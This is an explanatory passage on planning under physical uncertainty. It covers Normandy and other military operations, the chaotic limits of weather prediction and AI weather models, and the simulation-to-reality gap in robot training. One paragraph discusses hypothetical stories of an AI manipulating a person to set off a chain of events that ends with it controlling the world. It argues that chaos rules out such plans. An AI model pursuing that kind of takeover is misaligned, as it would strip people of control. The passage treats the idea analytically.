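The Normandy landings of June 1944 depended on the sea even more than the Gaza pier did, but their planners had allowed for some delay. They wanted moonlight for the paratroopers and a low tide soon after dawn for the landing craft, which left 5, 6 and 7 June as suitable dates. James Stagg, chief meteorologist to the Allied commander Dwight Eisenhower, had to reconcile the forecasts of three teams that often disagreed. Early on 4 June, with high winds and low cloud expected, Eisenhower postponed the landings by a day, and ships already at sea had to turn back. That evening Stagg forecast a short improvement, and Eisenhower chose 6 June.

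Conditions that day were still poor. Rough water sank many of the amphibious tanks off Omaha Beach, and cloud caused bombers to miss the defences there. But the Germans, who had fewer weather observations from the Atlantic, did not expect a landing in such weather, and Field Marshal Erwin Rommel had gone home to Germany. The Allies needed only a forecast that was accurate enough a day or two ahead, and a plan that could wait for it.

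The Allies had less protection against the next storm. They had towed two artificial harbours, called Mulberries, across the Channel in pieces. A gale that began on 19 June and lasted about three days wrecked the American one off Omaha. The British one at Arromanches, partly sheltered by rocks offshore, was damaged but survived, and engineers repaired it with parts from the wreck. The Americans went back to unloading directly onto the beach and soon landed more cargo that way than the planners had thought possible. If Eisenhower had waited for the next suitable tides, about two weeks later, the landings could have run into this gale.

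| Event | Could the planners have known? | What made up for it? |
|---|---|---|
| Lost lift at Abbottabad | Probably, by testing beside a solid wall | Pilot's training, standby helicopter |
| Stuck planes in Iran | They did foresee it, according to Trump | More planes, strikes to keep the enemy away |
| Damage to the Gaza pier | Yes, the wave limit was in the guidance | Ashdod, for part of the aid |
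| Bad weather on 5 June 1944 | Only shortly beforehand | Other suitable dates |
| Gale of 19 June 1944 | Not when they designed the harbours | Second harbour, open beaches |

Better prediction would have helped most at Abbottabad and Gaza, where the missing knowledge was easy to obtain or somebody already had it. In Normandy the planners could not have known the date of a gale months ahead, but they could prepare for one. Several of the useful backups worked differently from the equipment that failed. An ordinary port withstands waves that break up a floating pier, and a ship that unloads on the sand doesn't need a pier.

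### Does better technology remove friction?

Watts wrote *Clausewitzian Friction and Future War* in response to people who thought technology would soon make such troubles rare. After the 1991 Gulf War, Admiral William Owens and others expected networks of sensors and computers to show commanders almost everything on a battlefield. Watts argues that better equipment would leave many of Clausewitz's sources of friction in place, including danger, exhaustion and poor information. Commanders can take in only so much information, however good their sensors. Combat is also nonlinear, so differences too small to measure can lead to very different outcomes.

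New equipment can also bring new difficulties. Laser-guided bombs were far more accurate, but a crew had to see the target to guide them, which is why low cloud could prevent so many stealth aircraft from bombing their targets in Baghdad. An aircraft that can land without a proper runway lets planners use more sites, but the ground at some of them may be too soft to support it.

Critics can accept all of this and still reject the idea that friction only moves around. Watts has no common unit for a missing tanker, a bank of cloud and a frightened soldier, so nobody can add them up and check whether the total has fallen. Some difficulties have certainly shrunk. Satellite navigation would have told the helicopter crews of 1980 where they were even inside the dust. Machines also do not get tired or afraid, although they break down in other ways. And if the difference in friction between two sides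 decides battles, as Watts believes, technology can be decisive just by reducing one side's friction to a level that its reserves can handle.

The two missions to Iran seem to support these critics. In 2026 American transport planes again landed in the Iranian desert at night and the force again lost aircraft, but this time everyone came home. But the later mission had support from far more aircraft and followed weeks of bombing, so the comparison doesn't show whether better technology or greater resources explains the better outcome.

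Planners may also respond to an improvement by making a more ambitious plan, much as the growing ground force used up spare helicopter capacity in 1980. A force with more reliable aircraft might fly further or carry fewer spares, and so fail about as often as before. Watts argues persuasively that friction will persist, but less persuasively that reducing it in one place must increase it in another. Failures could stay equally common because planners chose harder missions.

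### What famous operations cannot show

People remember operations that went badly wrong or nearly did, so these cases cannot show how often physical surprises happen. Suppose 100 of 1,000 operations suffer a serious surprise, and 20 of those fail while 80 recover. If historians write about every failure, a tenth of the recoveries and a hundredth of the 900 smooth operations, they will describe 37 operations. Of those 37, 76% will involve a surprise and 54% will be failures, although the true rates are 10% and 2%.

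The numbers are invented, but the 2026 war shows the same tendency. According to Trump, American forces had flown more than 10,000 combat sorties over Iran by the time the F-15E went down. It was the first crewed American aircraft confirmed lost to Iranian fire in the war, and its flight received more attention than thousands of uneventful ones. Secrecy distorts the sample further, because a raid that goes smoothly may never become public.

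The Defense Department's inspector general reviewed all 11 exercises that used the department's ship-to-shore equipment between 2014 and 2024, and this list gives a fairer picture because it was made for another purpose. In one exercise, crews damaged several vessels by lifting them improperly. In another, a craft took on bad fuel and lost two days. Two of the larger exercises, in 2022 and 2023, had no reported damage. But the list depends on units reporting their own accidents, and no enemy was trying to stop the exercises.

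A single outcome is also weak evidence of a plan's quality. Suppose a good plan works 80% of the time and a poor one 50% of the time, and an observer initially considers the two equally likely. After one success, the chance that the plan was good rises only from 50% to about 62%. Enemy action makes plans even harder to judge. Iranian troops might have reached the stranded planes sooner, and the Germans might have expected a landing on 6 June. Before the landings, Eisenhower wrote a short statement accepting the blame in case they failed. If they had, historians might now call his decision reckless, even though he would have made it on the same forecast.

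## How far ahead can any intelligence predict the physical world?

The planners of the Normandy landings knew months ahead when the tide would be low on 6 June 1944, but only a day or two ahead whether the wind would allow a landing. Tides and weather both follow well-understood physical laws. A tide table that is slightly wrong about today's water level will be about equally wrong next month, but a slight error in a description of today's atmosphere grows until the forecast is useless.

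In a chaotic system such as the atmosphere, an error that starts at size *ε* and grows exponentially at rate *λ* reaches *ε* × e^(*λt*) after time *t*. A forecast stops being useful once the error reaches *Δ*, the largest error the planner can tolerate. That happens after a time of about

*T* = (1/*λ*) × ln(*Δ*/*ε*)

Better measurement extends a forecast only slowly, because the forecast's range grows with the logarithm of the measurement's accuracy. If errors double every day, cutting the initial error to a tenth extends the forecast by about 3.3 days, and each further tenfold cut adds the same amount. An instrument a million times more accurate would add about 20 days.

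Errors grow at very different rates in different systems. AI Impacts estimates that errors in a forecast of individual brain cells grow large in under a second, while the slow churning of rock in the Earth's mantle probably stays predictable for 100,000 years or more. Earthquakes are still hard to predict, partly because nobody can measure what is happening inside a fault. Many things that planners rely on are not chaotic. Engineers usually design machines so that small disturbances die out, and the formula sets no limit on how far ahead their behavior can be forecast.

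### Twelve bounces

AI Impacts illustrates the formula with a simplified game of pinball. Three disks, each with a radius *R* of 2 cm, stand in a triangle with gaps *L* of 5 cm between them. The board is flat and frictionless, and the player wants the ball to keep bouncing between the disks.

Suppose the ball's path is off by a small distance *d*. Because the disk is curved, the ball hits a spot where the surface is tilted by at least *d*/*R* from the expected angle. Reflection doubles this error, so the ball leaves at an angle that is off by at least 2*d*/*R*. After it crosses the gap, its path is off by at least 2*Ld*/*R*, which is five times *d*.

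| Error at launch | Bounces until the error reaches 2 cm |
|---|---|
| 1 millimetre | 2 |
| 0.1 millimetre | 3 |
| 1 micrometre | 6 |
| 0.1 nanometre, about the size of an atom | 12 |

An error of 2 cm is enough to turn a direct hit on a disk into a miss. Each tenfold improvement in aim adds only about 1.4 bounces, so a player who can place the ball to within a tenth of a millimetre would gain about nine bounces by becoming a million times more precise.

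Quantum mechanics allows something as heavy as a pinball to be aimed more finely than the width of an atom. AI Impacts says it doesn't, because a more exact position would make the ball's speed less certain. But if an 80-gram ball's position is known to an atom's width, its speed need only be uncertain by less than 10^-23 metres per second, which is far too little to matter. Heat and the atomic roughness of surfaces are better reasons to expect a limit near the width of an atom. The mistake hardly changes the conclusion. A rough calculation puts the quantum limit for such a ball near 10^-17 metres, ten million times finer than an atom, and even that precision would let someone predict only about 22 bounces instead of 12.

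### Does chaos limit every intelligence?

In 1814 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace wrote that nothing would be uncertain to a mind that knew the position of everything and every force acting on it. Heninger and Johnson answer that such prediction requires exact knowledge of the present, which nobody can have, and that in a chaotic system approximate knowledge of the present gives no knowledge of the distant future. They distinguish tasks that humans already do almost perfectly, like tic-tac-toe, from tasks so hard that even a superintelligence would do them badly. Long-range forecasts of chaotic systems are in the second group.

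A forecaster can often predict the statistics of a chaotic system even when its exact course is unknowable. For example, a forecaster can use past records to estimate how often it will rain in Paris next April, but cannot say whether it will rain on a particular day. Statistical predictions may also fail if the statistics change unpredictably, or if the system can settle into several different patterns depending on how it starts.

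The weak point in AI Impacts' argument is the claim that a player who can't predict the ball can't plan a strategy that works consistently. Yet AI Impacts itself describes professional pinball players using such a strategy. They catch the ball on a flipper and shoot it up a ramp that scores points and returns it to the flipper, so it spends little time among the bumpers. This makes for a dull game, and AI Impacts guesses that designers added ramps that release extra balls to bring the chaos back. Critics can fairly object that the 12-bounce calculation sets no limit on the score, because it describes a ball that nobody is touching.

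A player can also steer the ball. A machine that nudged it after every bounce, with sensors and magnets accurate to a tenth of a millimetre, could keep it on course all day, although it could forecast only three bounces from launch. The error would grow to half a millimetre by the next disk, and the machine would then cut it back. If the machine could act only at every fourth bounce, the error would reach 6 cm in between and it would lose control of the ball. Steering therefore still depends on prediction, but only as far as the next correction. Some unstable systems can be kept steady without any measurement or forecast. For example, a pendulum balanced upside down will stay up if its pivot vibrates fast enough.

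Economists have studied the same trade-off. Millner (2018) argues in *Prediction* that short-run forecasts can partly replace long-run ones when people can adjust what they do over time. In his model with Daniel Heyen, conditions change partly at random, and a decision-maker earns more by being well adapted to them but pays for each adjustment. LSE's *Valuing predictability* reports that the two economists calculated how much accuracy is worth at each distance into the future and found that accuracy about the near future was often worth more, even when adjustment costs were high and the long run was very uncertain. This is because the decision-maker can wait for better forecasts of the distant future as it gets closer.

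This doesn't help someone who has to commit early. The American Economic Association contrasts Millner and Heyen's decision-maker with a farmer, who chooses a crop at the start of the season and can't switch if the rain fails. Much physical work also requires early commitment. In 1944, for instance, nobody could move an artificial harbour out of the way of a gale.

The argument from chaos limits forecasts and also rules out certain plans. AI Impacts mentions stories in which an AI says something that slightly changes one person's tone of voice, which sets off a chain of accidents that ends with the AI controlling the world. No intelligence could plan that, because somewhere in the chain the outcome depends on something chaotic that nobody is correcting. The argument does not show that a superintelligence would perform poorly at tasks where it can choose a predictable route or keep intervening.

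AI Impacts rejects a stronger version of this argument from the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman, who proposed that intelligence matters less in jobs with long time horizons, and that humans with narrow AI tools could therefore compete with a superintelligence. They cited Swedish data in which doctors, lawyers and economists had higher cognitive scores than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. AI Impacts replies that chaos reduces the benefit of extra intelligence but does not eliminate it, and that the Swedish pattern could arise because leaders also need other qualities, such as charisma.

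### The two-week limit

Weather is a good test of these ideas because forecasters can check their predictions every day. By the usual estimate, useful forecasts have lengthened by about one day per decade, so a six-day forecast today is about as good as a five-day forecast was ten years ago. Heninger and Johnson point out that this gain has been roughly linear while computing power has grown exponentially. One would expect this from the formula if the extra computing power steadily shrank the errors.

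Most meteorologists believe that this progress will stop at around two weeks. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace the figure to a 1966 study of an early computer model in which errors doubled every five days. In 1969 the mathematician and meteorologist Edward Lorenz gave a deeper reason for a limit. Under the simple formula, better measurements can always extend the forecast. But errors in small features, such as individual clouds, grow much faster than errors in large ones, and they spread to larger scales. Halving the size of the smallest feature a forecaster can see therefore adds less time than the previous halving did.

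An example with invented numbers shows how this produces a fixed limit. Suppose an error takes five days to spread from weather patterns 5,000 km across to patterns 10,000 km across. Suppose also that each earlier doubling in size takes 63% as long as the one after it, a ratio that follows from a standard theory of turbulence. A forecaster who knew every feature down to about 300 km across could see 12.2 days ahead. Perfect knowledge down to 10 km would extend this to 13.4 days, and perfect knowledge of everything smaller would add about three hours. This fixed limit is the "butterfly effect" in the strict sense, although many people use the phrase for any sensitivity to small errors.

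Lorenz's 1969 model left out important processes, as he later acknowledged, but more realistic simulations produce similar estimates. In a 2019 study, the meteorologist Fuqing Zhang and colleagues ran some of the most detailed global models then available from almost identical starting points. Kerry Emanuel, a co-author, told Penn State that the limit of prediction is around two weeks, close to Lorenz's estimate. According to Vonich and Hakim, the study found that cutting today's errors in the starting conditions to a tenth would extend useful forecasts for the middle latitudes to about 15 days. Other simulations have reached 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics.

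A conference abstract, *What are the Ultimate Limits for Multi-scale Weather Predictability?*, puts the current practical limit at about 10 days. That leaves about five days to gain, which would take half a century at the historical rate of progress. In a paper with George Craig, Selz (2023) explains that ordinary growth of large-scale errors limits today's forecasts more than the butterfly effect does, and that this would change only if starting errors fell to 10–20% of their present size.

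### What AI weather models changed

A conventional forecast solves the equations of fluid motion on a grid. An AI weather model instead learns from about 40 years of reconstructed past weather. It takes the state of the atmosphere at one moment, outputs the state some 6 to 24 hours later, then uses that output as its next input.

According to *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026), AI weather models now beat the best conventional ones on many standard scores for forecasts up to 10 days ahead, and they run 10,000 to 100,000 times faster. In Selz's experiments, five three-day forecasts took 16 hours of processor time with Pangu-Weather, an AI model from the Chinese company Huawei. A conventional model took 2,900 hours at a similar resolution, and 1.3 million hours at a resolution fine enough to simulate storm clouds directly. Leading forecasting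 centres have begun to use AI models daily. The speed is useful partly because forecasters can run many forecasts from slightly different starting points and see how far they spread apart.

AI weather models have improved the speed of forecasts much more than their range. Forecasters commonly call a forecast useful while its predicted departures from normal weather have a correlation of at least 0.6 with the observed ones. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that, by this standard, Pangu-Weather stays useful for 9.3 days, well inside the classic limit. The paper also notes that AI models have failed to forecast some extremes with no precedent in their training data. This weakness matters to planners because a storm unlike any in the past 40 years is more likely to wreck a plan than an ordinary storm.

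### A month of skill, in hindsight

Vonich and Hakim report useful forecast skill for 27.5 days and a detectable trace of it until day 33. They used GraphCast, an AI model from Google DeepMind, and changed only the starting conditions, not the model. They ran a forecast, compared it with the weather that followed, and calculated how each number in the starting conditions had contributed to the error. Then they adjusted those numbers slightly and ran the forecast again, repeating this hundreds of times while they lengthened the period the forecast had to match.

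They did this for 732 starting times in 2020, matching the first 14 days of weather after each. The adjustments were about as large as the normal uncertainty in weather observations, yet they cut the error at ten days by 86% on average and by at least 77% in every case. The month-long results come from 61 of these starting times, for which the researchers used more precise arithmetic and matched 32 days.

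But finding the right starting point required knowing the later weather. In pinball, for example, errors grow fivefold at each bounce, so anyone who watches where the ball goes for 12 bounces can work backwards and deduce its launch position to within the width of an atom. The chaos makes this precision possible by magnifying tiny differences until they are easy to see, but the observer can deduce the position this precisely only after the 12 bounces are over.

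A starting point found in this way may also be fitted to effects that had other causes. Suppose somebody bumps the pinball table after the sixth bounce. A model of an undisturbed table will still have some launch position that sends the ball to the same series of disks, so a fitted "forecast" would appear to have predicted the bump. Similarly, an adjusted starting point could compensate for GraphCast's mistakes or for small disturbances that arose later.

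Vonich and Hakim tested for some of this by giving their adjusted starting points to Pangu-Weather. At four days, the adjustments reduced GraphCast's error by 62% but Pangu-Weather's by only 21%, and they made some of Pangu-Weather's forecasts worse. Pangu-Weather could use only part of the adjusted data, which made the comparison a little unfair to the method. Still, Vonich and Hakim conclude that the adjustments partly correct errors specific to GraphCast.

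Another of their results suggests that little of the improvement might carry over to live forecasting. They added the average of all 732 adjustments to the ordinary starting conditions, which a forecaster could do without knowing how each case turned out, and the error fell by 1–2%. Most of the full improvement came from adjustments specific to each date, and the similarity between adjustments faded within a day or two.

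The experiment still did more than fit a curve. At the longest range, the starting conditions had only 1.6% as many adjustable numbers as there were weather values to match. The average adjustment also strengthened the tropical circulation, which other researchers believe the standard weather records understate. Vonich and Hakim claim to have shown that good starting conditions exist, but they leave open whether anyone could find them in time for a forecast.

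### Do AI models contain the butterfly effect?

Vonich and Hakim suggest that the real atmosphere may be predictable at large scales for at least a month, and that small errors may affect large-scale patterns less than most meteorologists think. This conclusion depends on whether GraphCast handles small errors realistically.

In 2023, Selz and Craig found reason to doubt that AI weather models can show the limits of forecasting. They started Pangu-Weather, an AI model, and a conventional model from sets of almost identical conditions that differed by a thousandth of today's typical uncertainty. The differences grew very rapidly at first in the conventional model but slowly in Pangu-Weather, where their energy after three days was about 100,000 times too small. Anyone who relied on Pangu-Weather to find the limits of forecasting would wrongly conclude that there were none. With starting errors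 of today's size, however, it behaved mostly realistically, so this flaw does little harm to everyday forecasts.

*Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (Selz and Craig, 2026) extended the test to six AI models, including GraphCast. None reproduced the butterfly effect in a physically consistent way. In some models, errors grew quickly at first, but this growth came from numerical noise, and in some cases it disappeared when the researchers ran the same model on a different type of processor. Chen and colleagues then examined four models that generate ranges of possible outcomes. Errors in these models did spread from small scales to large ones, but the models had trouble reproducing the rapid early growth at small scales. All three studies used the same start date for their forecasts, 26 June 2021, which Selz and Craig first chose for its strong storms over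 North America.

Hassanzadeh and colleagues used other dates and simpler simulated systems, and offer an explanation for both the accuracy and the missing butterfly effect. The training data leave out small, fast weather features. A model trained on these data learns how those features affect the large pattern on average, without the rapid error growth that comes with simulating each one. Pangu-Weather has versions with different time steps. As the researchers moved from the 24-hour version to the 1-hour version, error growth became more like the butterfly effect, while the useful range fell from 9.3 days to 2.0.

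Good forecasts from an AI model are therefore poor evidence of how far ahead the weather could ever be predicted. But conventional models are not a perfect standard either. Nobody can run the real atmosphere twice from almost the same starting point, so the case for a two-week limit rests largely on simulations. Hassanzadeh and colleagues warn that an AI model is not necessarily wrong just because it disagrees with a conventional one. The limit is probably real, because many different physical models show it, but its length at the largest scales is less certain than the two-week figure suggests.

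### One dust cloud

All of these ranges apply to weather patterns hundreds or thousands of kilometres across. Vonich and Hakim's version of GraphCast divides the world into cells one degree wide, or about 110 km at the equator, and can't represent an individual storm. Smaller features become unpredictable much sooner. According to Selz and Craig, even tiny errors completely scramble the cloud pattern in stormy regions within 6 to 12 hours, but take about two weeks to scramble the planetary pattern. AI models are also less convincing at fine scales. *Good Forecast, Missing Physics*, a post about the AI model GenCast, compares the model's small-scale output to static on an old television.

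A forecaster might be able to say a week ahead that a desert region will probably be windy, and a day ahead that storms are likely in the afternoon. It may be only a few hours beforehand that the forecaster can tell where one storm will raise dust and whether that dust will lie across a particular flight path. Dust that has hung in the air for a day is easier to forecast, as long as somebody has seen it. Even a perfect forecast of the large-scale weather might not have shown the dust that the helicopter crews met over Iran in 1980.

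## What is the gap between simulation and reality, and why does it grow over a long task?

Robot engineers use simulations mainly for training. A learning program controls a simulated robot and adjusts the robot's policy, the rule that maps what it observes to what it does next, until the robot performs well. The engineers then run the same policy on a real machine, which is subject to everything the simulation left out.

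*The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2026) surveys why engineers train robots in simulation. A modern simulator can run thousands of robots at once, faster than real time, and can repeat a trial exactly. Falls in simulation also damage no hardware. *ASAP* (2025), a project that taught athletic movements to humanoid robots, shows how real practice can damage the machines. The researchers needed more than 400 recordings of a real robot in motion to correct their simulator for the whole body. The movements overheated the joint motors and two robots broke, so the researchers corrected only the ankles.

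### Two gaps

Aljalbout and colleagues define the reality gap as the difference between the simulated environment and the real one. It includes differences in dynamics (what happens after an action) and in perception (what the sensors report). The performance gap is the difference between how well a given policy does in simulation and in reality:

*G* = |*J*ₛ(*π*) − *J*ᵣ(*π*)|

Here *π* is the policy, and *J*ₛ and *J*ᵣ are its expected total rewards in simulation and in reality. Each total is the sum of the rewards at every step *t*, each multiplied by *γ*^*t*. The discount factor *γ* is slightly below 1, so later rewards count for less. If the only reward is one point for finishing the task, and discounting is negligible, *J* is the success rate. A policy that succeeds 95% of the time in simulation and 70% of the time in reality then has a performance gap of 25 percentage points.

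Engineers want a policy that performs well in reality, and the gap between simulated and real performance matters because they usually choose a policy by its simulated score. The survey describes the goal as minimizing this gap, but a small gap doesn't make a policy good. Taken literally, that goal would allow a policy that always fails in both simulation and reality, because its gap is zero.

### Where simulators go wrong

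Contact and friction cause much of the gap between simulation and reality. When a robot grips a cup, the surfaces deform and may alternate between sticking and slipping. Simulating this fully is slow, so most simulators use a few contact points and a simple friction rule. As a result, a real cup may slide in a grip that held it in simulation.

Flexible parts cause errors because most simulators treat a robot's limbs as rigid. A real arm bends and vibrates under a heavy load, so the hand is slightly off the position calculated from the joint angles.

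Few simulators include the battery, even though its voltage limits how hard a motor can turn. The voltage drops when the robot draws a lot of power and varies with the battery's temperature and age. A robot that can jump onto a box with a new battery may fall short with an old one.

Real sensor noise is more complicated than the noise in most simulators, which add the same kind of random error everywhere. A real depth camera becomes less accurate with distance and loses data at the edges of objects. Sensor readings also arrive late. If a hand moves at one metre per second and images of it arrive 50 milliseconds late, the hand is already 5 cm past the position shown.

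A robot's gears loosen with wear over months, and its motors behave differently as they warm up, so a simulator that matched the robot when it was new may not match it a year later.

Numerical integration introduces errors even when the equations are right, because a computer advances time in small jumps. Consider a weight that bounces on a frictionless spring once per second. The crudest method, which treats speed and force as constant during each jump, makes the bounce about 22% larger after one second if the jumps last 10 milliseconds. With jumps of one millisecond the error is only 2%, but the calculation takes ten times as long. Better methods reduce the error with less computation.

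People are perhaps the hardest thing to simulate. Simulated people usually follow preset paths and react in simple ways. A delivery robot trained among simulated pedestrians who always step aside may not stop for a real one who is looking at a phone.

Engineers can reduce some of these errors by measuring the real robot, but a measurement may fit several explanations. A block that is hard to push may be heavy or have a rough underside. Pushing it at a steady speed shows only the combined effect, so a simulator with the wrong weight and the wrong friction can still match the data. Pushing it at different accelerations would separate the two. Other differences, such as the exact turbulence around a drone, cannot be reduced in practice.

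### How small errors add up

Suppose a real gripper slips on 3% of steps and the simulated one on 2%. If one imagines the two running side by side and agreeing as often as these odds allow, they disagree on 1% of steps. Let *ε* be the largest such disagreement in any situation. The chance that simulation and reality have parted by step *H* is then at most

1 − (1 − *ε*)^*H*

The chance that simulation and reality still agree after many steps is calculated in the same way as the chance that every step in a chain succeeds. If *ε* is 0.1%, the chance that they have diverged is up to 10% after 100 steps and up to 63% after 1,000. A controller that issues 50 commands per second takes 1,000 steps in 20 seconds. To keep the chance of divergence below 10% over those 20 seconds, *ε* would have to be about one in 9,500.

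Lobel and Parr (2024) prove this limit in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* by tracking how much the probabilities of each state in simulation and in reality overlap. At least a fraction 1 − *ε* of the overlap remains after each step. More may remain, because paths that have diverged can later reach the same state.

A simpler limit is *H* × *ε*, capped at 100%. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) uses it for AI agents that choose between options by simulating each one. The paper compares them with agents that predict each option's value directly. The error limit for direct prediction doesn't depend on the number of simulated steps, but direct prediction is only better if its own error is small enough.

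### The simulation lemma

The classic result on how accurate a model must be comes from *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (Kearns and Singh, 2002). Kearns and Singh wanted to show that a program could explore an unknown environment, build a model of it and find a nearly optimal policy in a reasonable number of steps. To show this, they needed to know how errors in the model affect predictions of a policy's total reward.

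Their simulation lemma compares a real environment *M* with a model *M̂* that has the same states. They call *M̂* an *α*-approximation of *M* if two things are within *α* of their true values: the average payoff in every state, and the probability of moving from any state to any other under any action. The version with discounted payoffs has two conditions:

- *T* ≥ (1/(1 − *γ*)) × ln(*R*/(*η*(1 − *γ*)))
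- *M̂* is an *O*((*η*/(*NTG*))²)-approximation of *M*

If both hold, then for every policy *π* and every starting state *i*,

*V*(*i*) − *η* ≤ *V̂*(*i*) ≤ *V*(*i*) + *η*

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *V*(*i*), *V̂*(*i*) | Expected discounted total payoff of *π* from state *i*, in *M* and in *M̂* |
| *η* | Largest acceptable error in that total (*ε* in the original) |
| *N* | Number of states |
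| *T* | Number of steps after which later payoffs hardly matter |
| *G* | Largest possible total payoff over *T* steps |
| *R* | Largest average payoff in any state |
| *γ* | Discount factor |
| *O*(…) | At most a constant multiple of the expression in brackets |

A second version covers the average payoff per step and applies to policies whose average settles down within *T* steps.

The lemma assumes that the number of states is finite, that the program can observe which state it is in, and that average payoffs are never negative and have an upper limit. It also assumes that the model and reality share the same states, and this assumption matters most for physical work. If a simulator has no state in which a gear is cracked, the lemma gives no guarantee about a robot whose gear cracks.

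The required accuracy is extreme. With 1,000 states, payoffs between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, the discounted total can't exceed 10. To predict that total within 0.1, *T* must be at least 47, and every probability must then be correct to about one part in 20 trillion. The constant makes the requirement even stricter. Kearns and Singh only needed to show that the requirement does not grow exponentially with the length of the task, so they had little reason to make it realistic.

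Later researchers replaced the separate condition on each probability with a limit on their total difference, which removes *N*. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and the model predicts them exactly, the error in the total is at most *γε*/(1 − *γ*)², where *ε* is again the disagreement per step. The quantity 1/(1 − *γ*), called the effective horizon, is roughly the number of steps that matter. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that the error therefore grows with the square of the horizon. Lobel and Parr found that this formula overstates the error on long tasks because it can count the same lost probability repeatedly. Their own bound is the smallest possible under the same assumptions.

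| Effective horizon | Usual bound | Lobel and Parr's bound |
|---|---|---|
| 100 steps | 10% | 9% |
| 1,000 steps | 100% | 50% |
| 10,000 steps | 1,000% | 91% |

The table gives the largest possible error as a share of the highest possible total, with *ε* at 0.1%. An error of 1,000% is impossible, so the usual bound is uninformative for a task that long.

### Why real errors are usually smaller

Even the tighter bound describes a worst case. Lobel and Parr use an environment with two states to show that this case can occur. In one version, a policy stays in a good state and gets a point at every step. In the other, it has a small chance at each step of falling into a state that gives no points and has no exit. A robot is in a similar position if it drops a part down a drain, but it can usually straighten a part that it has put down slightly crooked.

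The disagreement *ε* is also the maximum across all situations, including ones the policy never meets. A simulator that handles collisions badly may still be adequate for a robot that never collides. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) gives a version of the lemma that instead averages the error over the states the policy visits in the model.

Under these bounds, a near miss can also count as a complete failure. If a simulator always puts the hand one millimetre from its true position, the simulated and real states never match exactly, so *ε* is 100%. For physical positions, it makes more sense to measure the distance between the simulated and real positions.

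*On Training in Imagination* (2026) does this for environments without randomness. Its bound applies when *γL*(1 + *K*) is less than 1, where *L* limits how much the environment can magnify a small difference and *K* limits how strongly the policy responds to one. Discounting then outweighs any growth in the error. But the formula assumes that any response could make the error worse. A policy that steers the robot back on course has a larger *K* than one that ignores errors, so its guarantee is worse even though it may perform better.

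### How feedback stops the accumulation

Suppose a robot's hand drifts one millimetre per step because the simulator used a slightly wrong weight for the hand. Without correction, the hand is a metre off after 1,000 steps. If the policy removes 20% of the error at every step, the error levels off at 5 mm, where each correction cancels the new drift.

Control theorists call a system contracting if nearby paths converge. *Contraction Theory for Nonlinear Stability Analysis and Learning-based Control* (2021) proves that a limited disturbance can push such a system only a limited distance off course. According to *Neural Contraction Metrics for Robust Estimation and Control* (2020), the effect of the initial error dies away exponentially, and the remaining error is at most proportional to the size of the disturbance divided by the rate of convergence. Doubling that rate therefore halves the limit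 on the remaining error, even if the simulator is no more accurate.

*ASAP* measured how errors build up without feedback by recording a humanoid's actions in one simulator and replaying them in another. On average, its body parts were 19.5 mm out of place after a quarter of a second, 33.3 mm after half a second and 80.8 mm after a full second. *ASAP* also tested a policy that could react as it went along. It was trained in one simulator and completed every motion in the other. From the first simulator to the second, its average distance from the movement it was copying rose from 111 to 114 mm on motions of medium difficulty and from 116 to 148 mm on hard ones. The two tests measure different distances, and both compare one simulator with another, but they suggest that feedback prevented most of the buildup.

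Many robots get some of this protection from a fast inner control loop. The policy chooses where the hand should go, and a simpler controller keeps pushing the hand towards that point, which stops errors from growing. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) notes that this makes the link between desired and actual position stable. However, Aljalbout and colleagues point out that manufacturers often restrict access to these controllers, so simulators tend to leave out their details. This omission can widen the reality gap.

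Feedback can't correct every error. If the position sensor is off by 3 mm, the hand will settle 3 mm from where it otherwise would, however often the policy corrects it. Some tasks, such as balancing a pole, also magnify errors, so weak corrections may not contain them. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that when a system may be unstable, no method that learns only from recorded demonstrations can rule out exponentially growing errors. That result is about imitation rather than simulators, but it shows that a policy needs to have learned the right corrections.

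A policy may also lack the information to use feedback well. Robots that learn from human demonstrations often carry out a sequence of actions lasting up to a second before they take in new observations. Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) found in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* that this practice mainly helps policies that receive only the last moment or two of observations, when the people they imitate relied on a longer memory. Once the policies could use a long enough history, those that reacted most often performed best.

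### Why a perfect simulator is unnecessary

Aljalbout and colleagues conclude that a simulator can't in practice copy the real world exactly, and doesn't need to, because a policy can succeed by tolerating the differences between the two. They describe research in which a model that was most accurate where the robot could earn high rewards led to better control than one that was equally accurate everywhere. In another study, choosing the simulator settings that made the robot perform best worked better than choosing the settings most likely to be true.

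Suppose a robot has to lift a 600-gram jar between two fingers, and its simulator overestimates the friction. In simulation, a force of 5 newtons from each finger is just enough, but the real jar needs 7.5. A policy that learned to use exactly 5 newtons works in simulation but drops the real jar. A policy that uses 10 newtons lifts the jar in both places, so it has no performance gap even though the simulator is just as wrong. But the extra force might crush something more fragile than a jar.

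## How far has robotics closed the gap?

Engineers can address the gap by making the simulator more accurate or by training a policy that copes with its errors. Aljalbout and colleagues recommend doing both. Under their method, engineers build a simulator that covers everything relevant to the task, correct it as far as they can and train a policy to tolerate the remaining errors. They then test the policy on the real robot, adjust the simulator and train again. By 2026 such methods had produced robots that walk and fly very well, but robots that handle objects still depend heavily on real-world data and on surroundings that people have arranged for them.

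### Correcting the simulator

The most direct method is to measure the real robot and fit the simulator to it, which engineers call system identification. They send the robot a series of motor commands and record how it moves. Then they replay the same commands in the simulator and calculate the average squared distance between the simulated and real states *s* over *T* steps:

*E* = (1/*T*) × Σ ‖*s*ₜ(simulated) − *s*ₜ(real)‖²

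Researchers adjust the simulator's settings, such as mass, friction and motor delay, to minimise *E*, the error between simulated and real motion. For example, if a real arm moving at one metre per second trails the simulated arm by 3 cm, adding a 30-millisecond delay to the simulated motor may remove most of the error.

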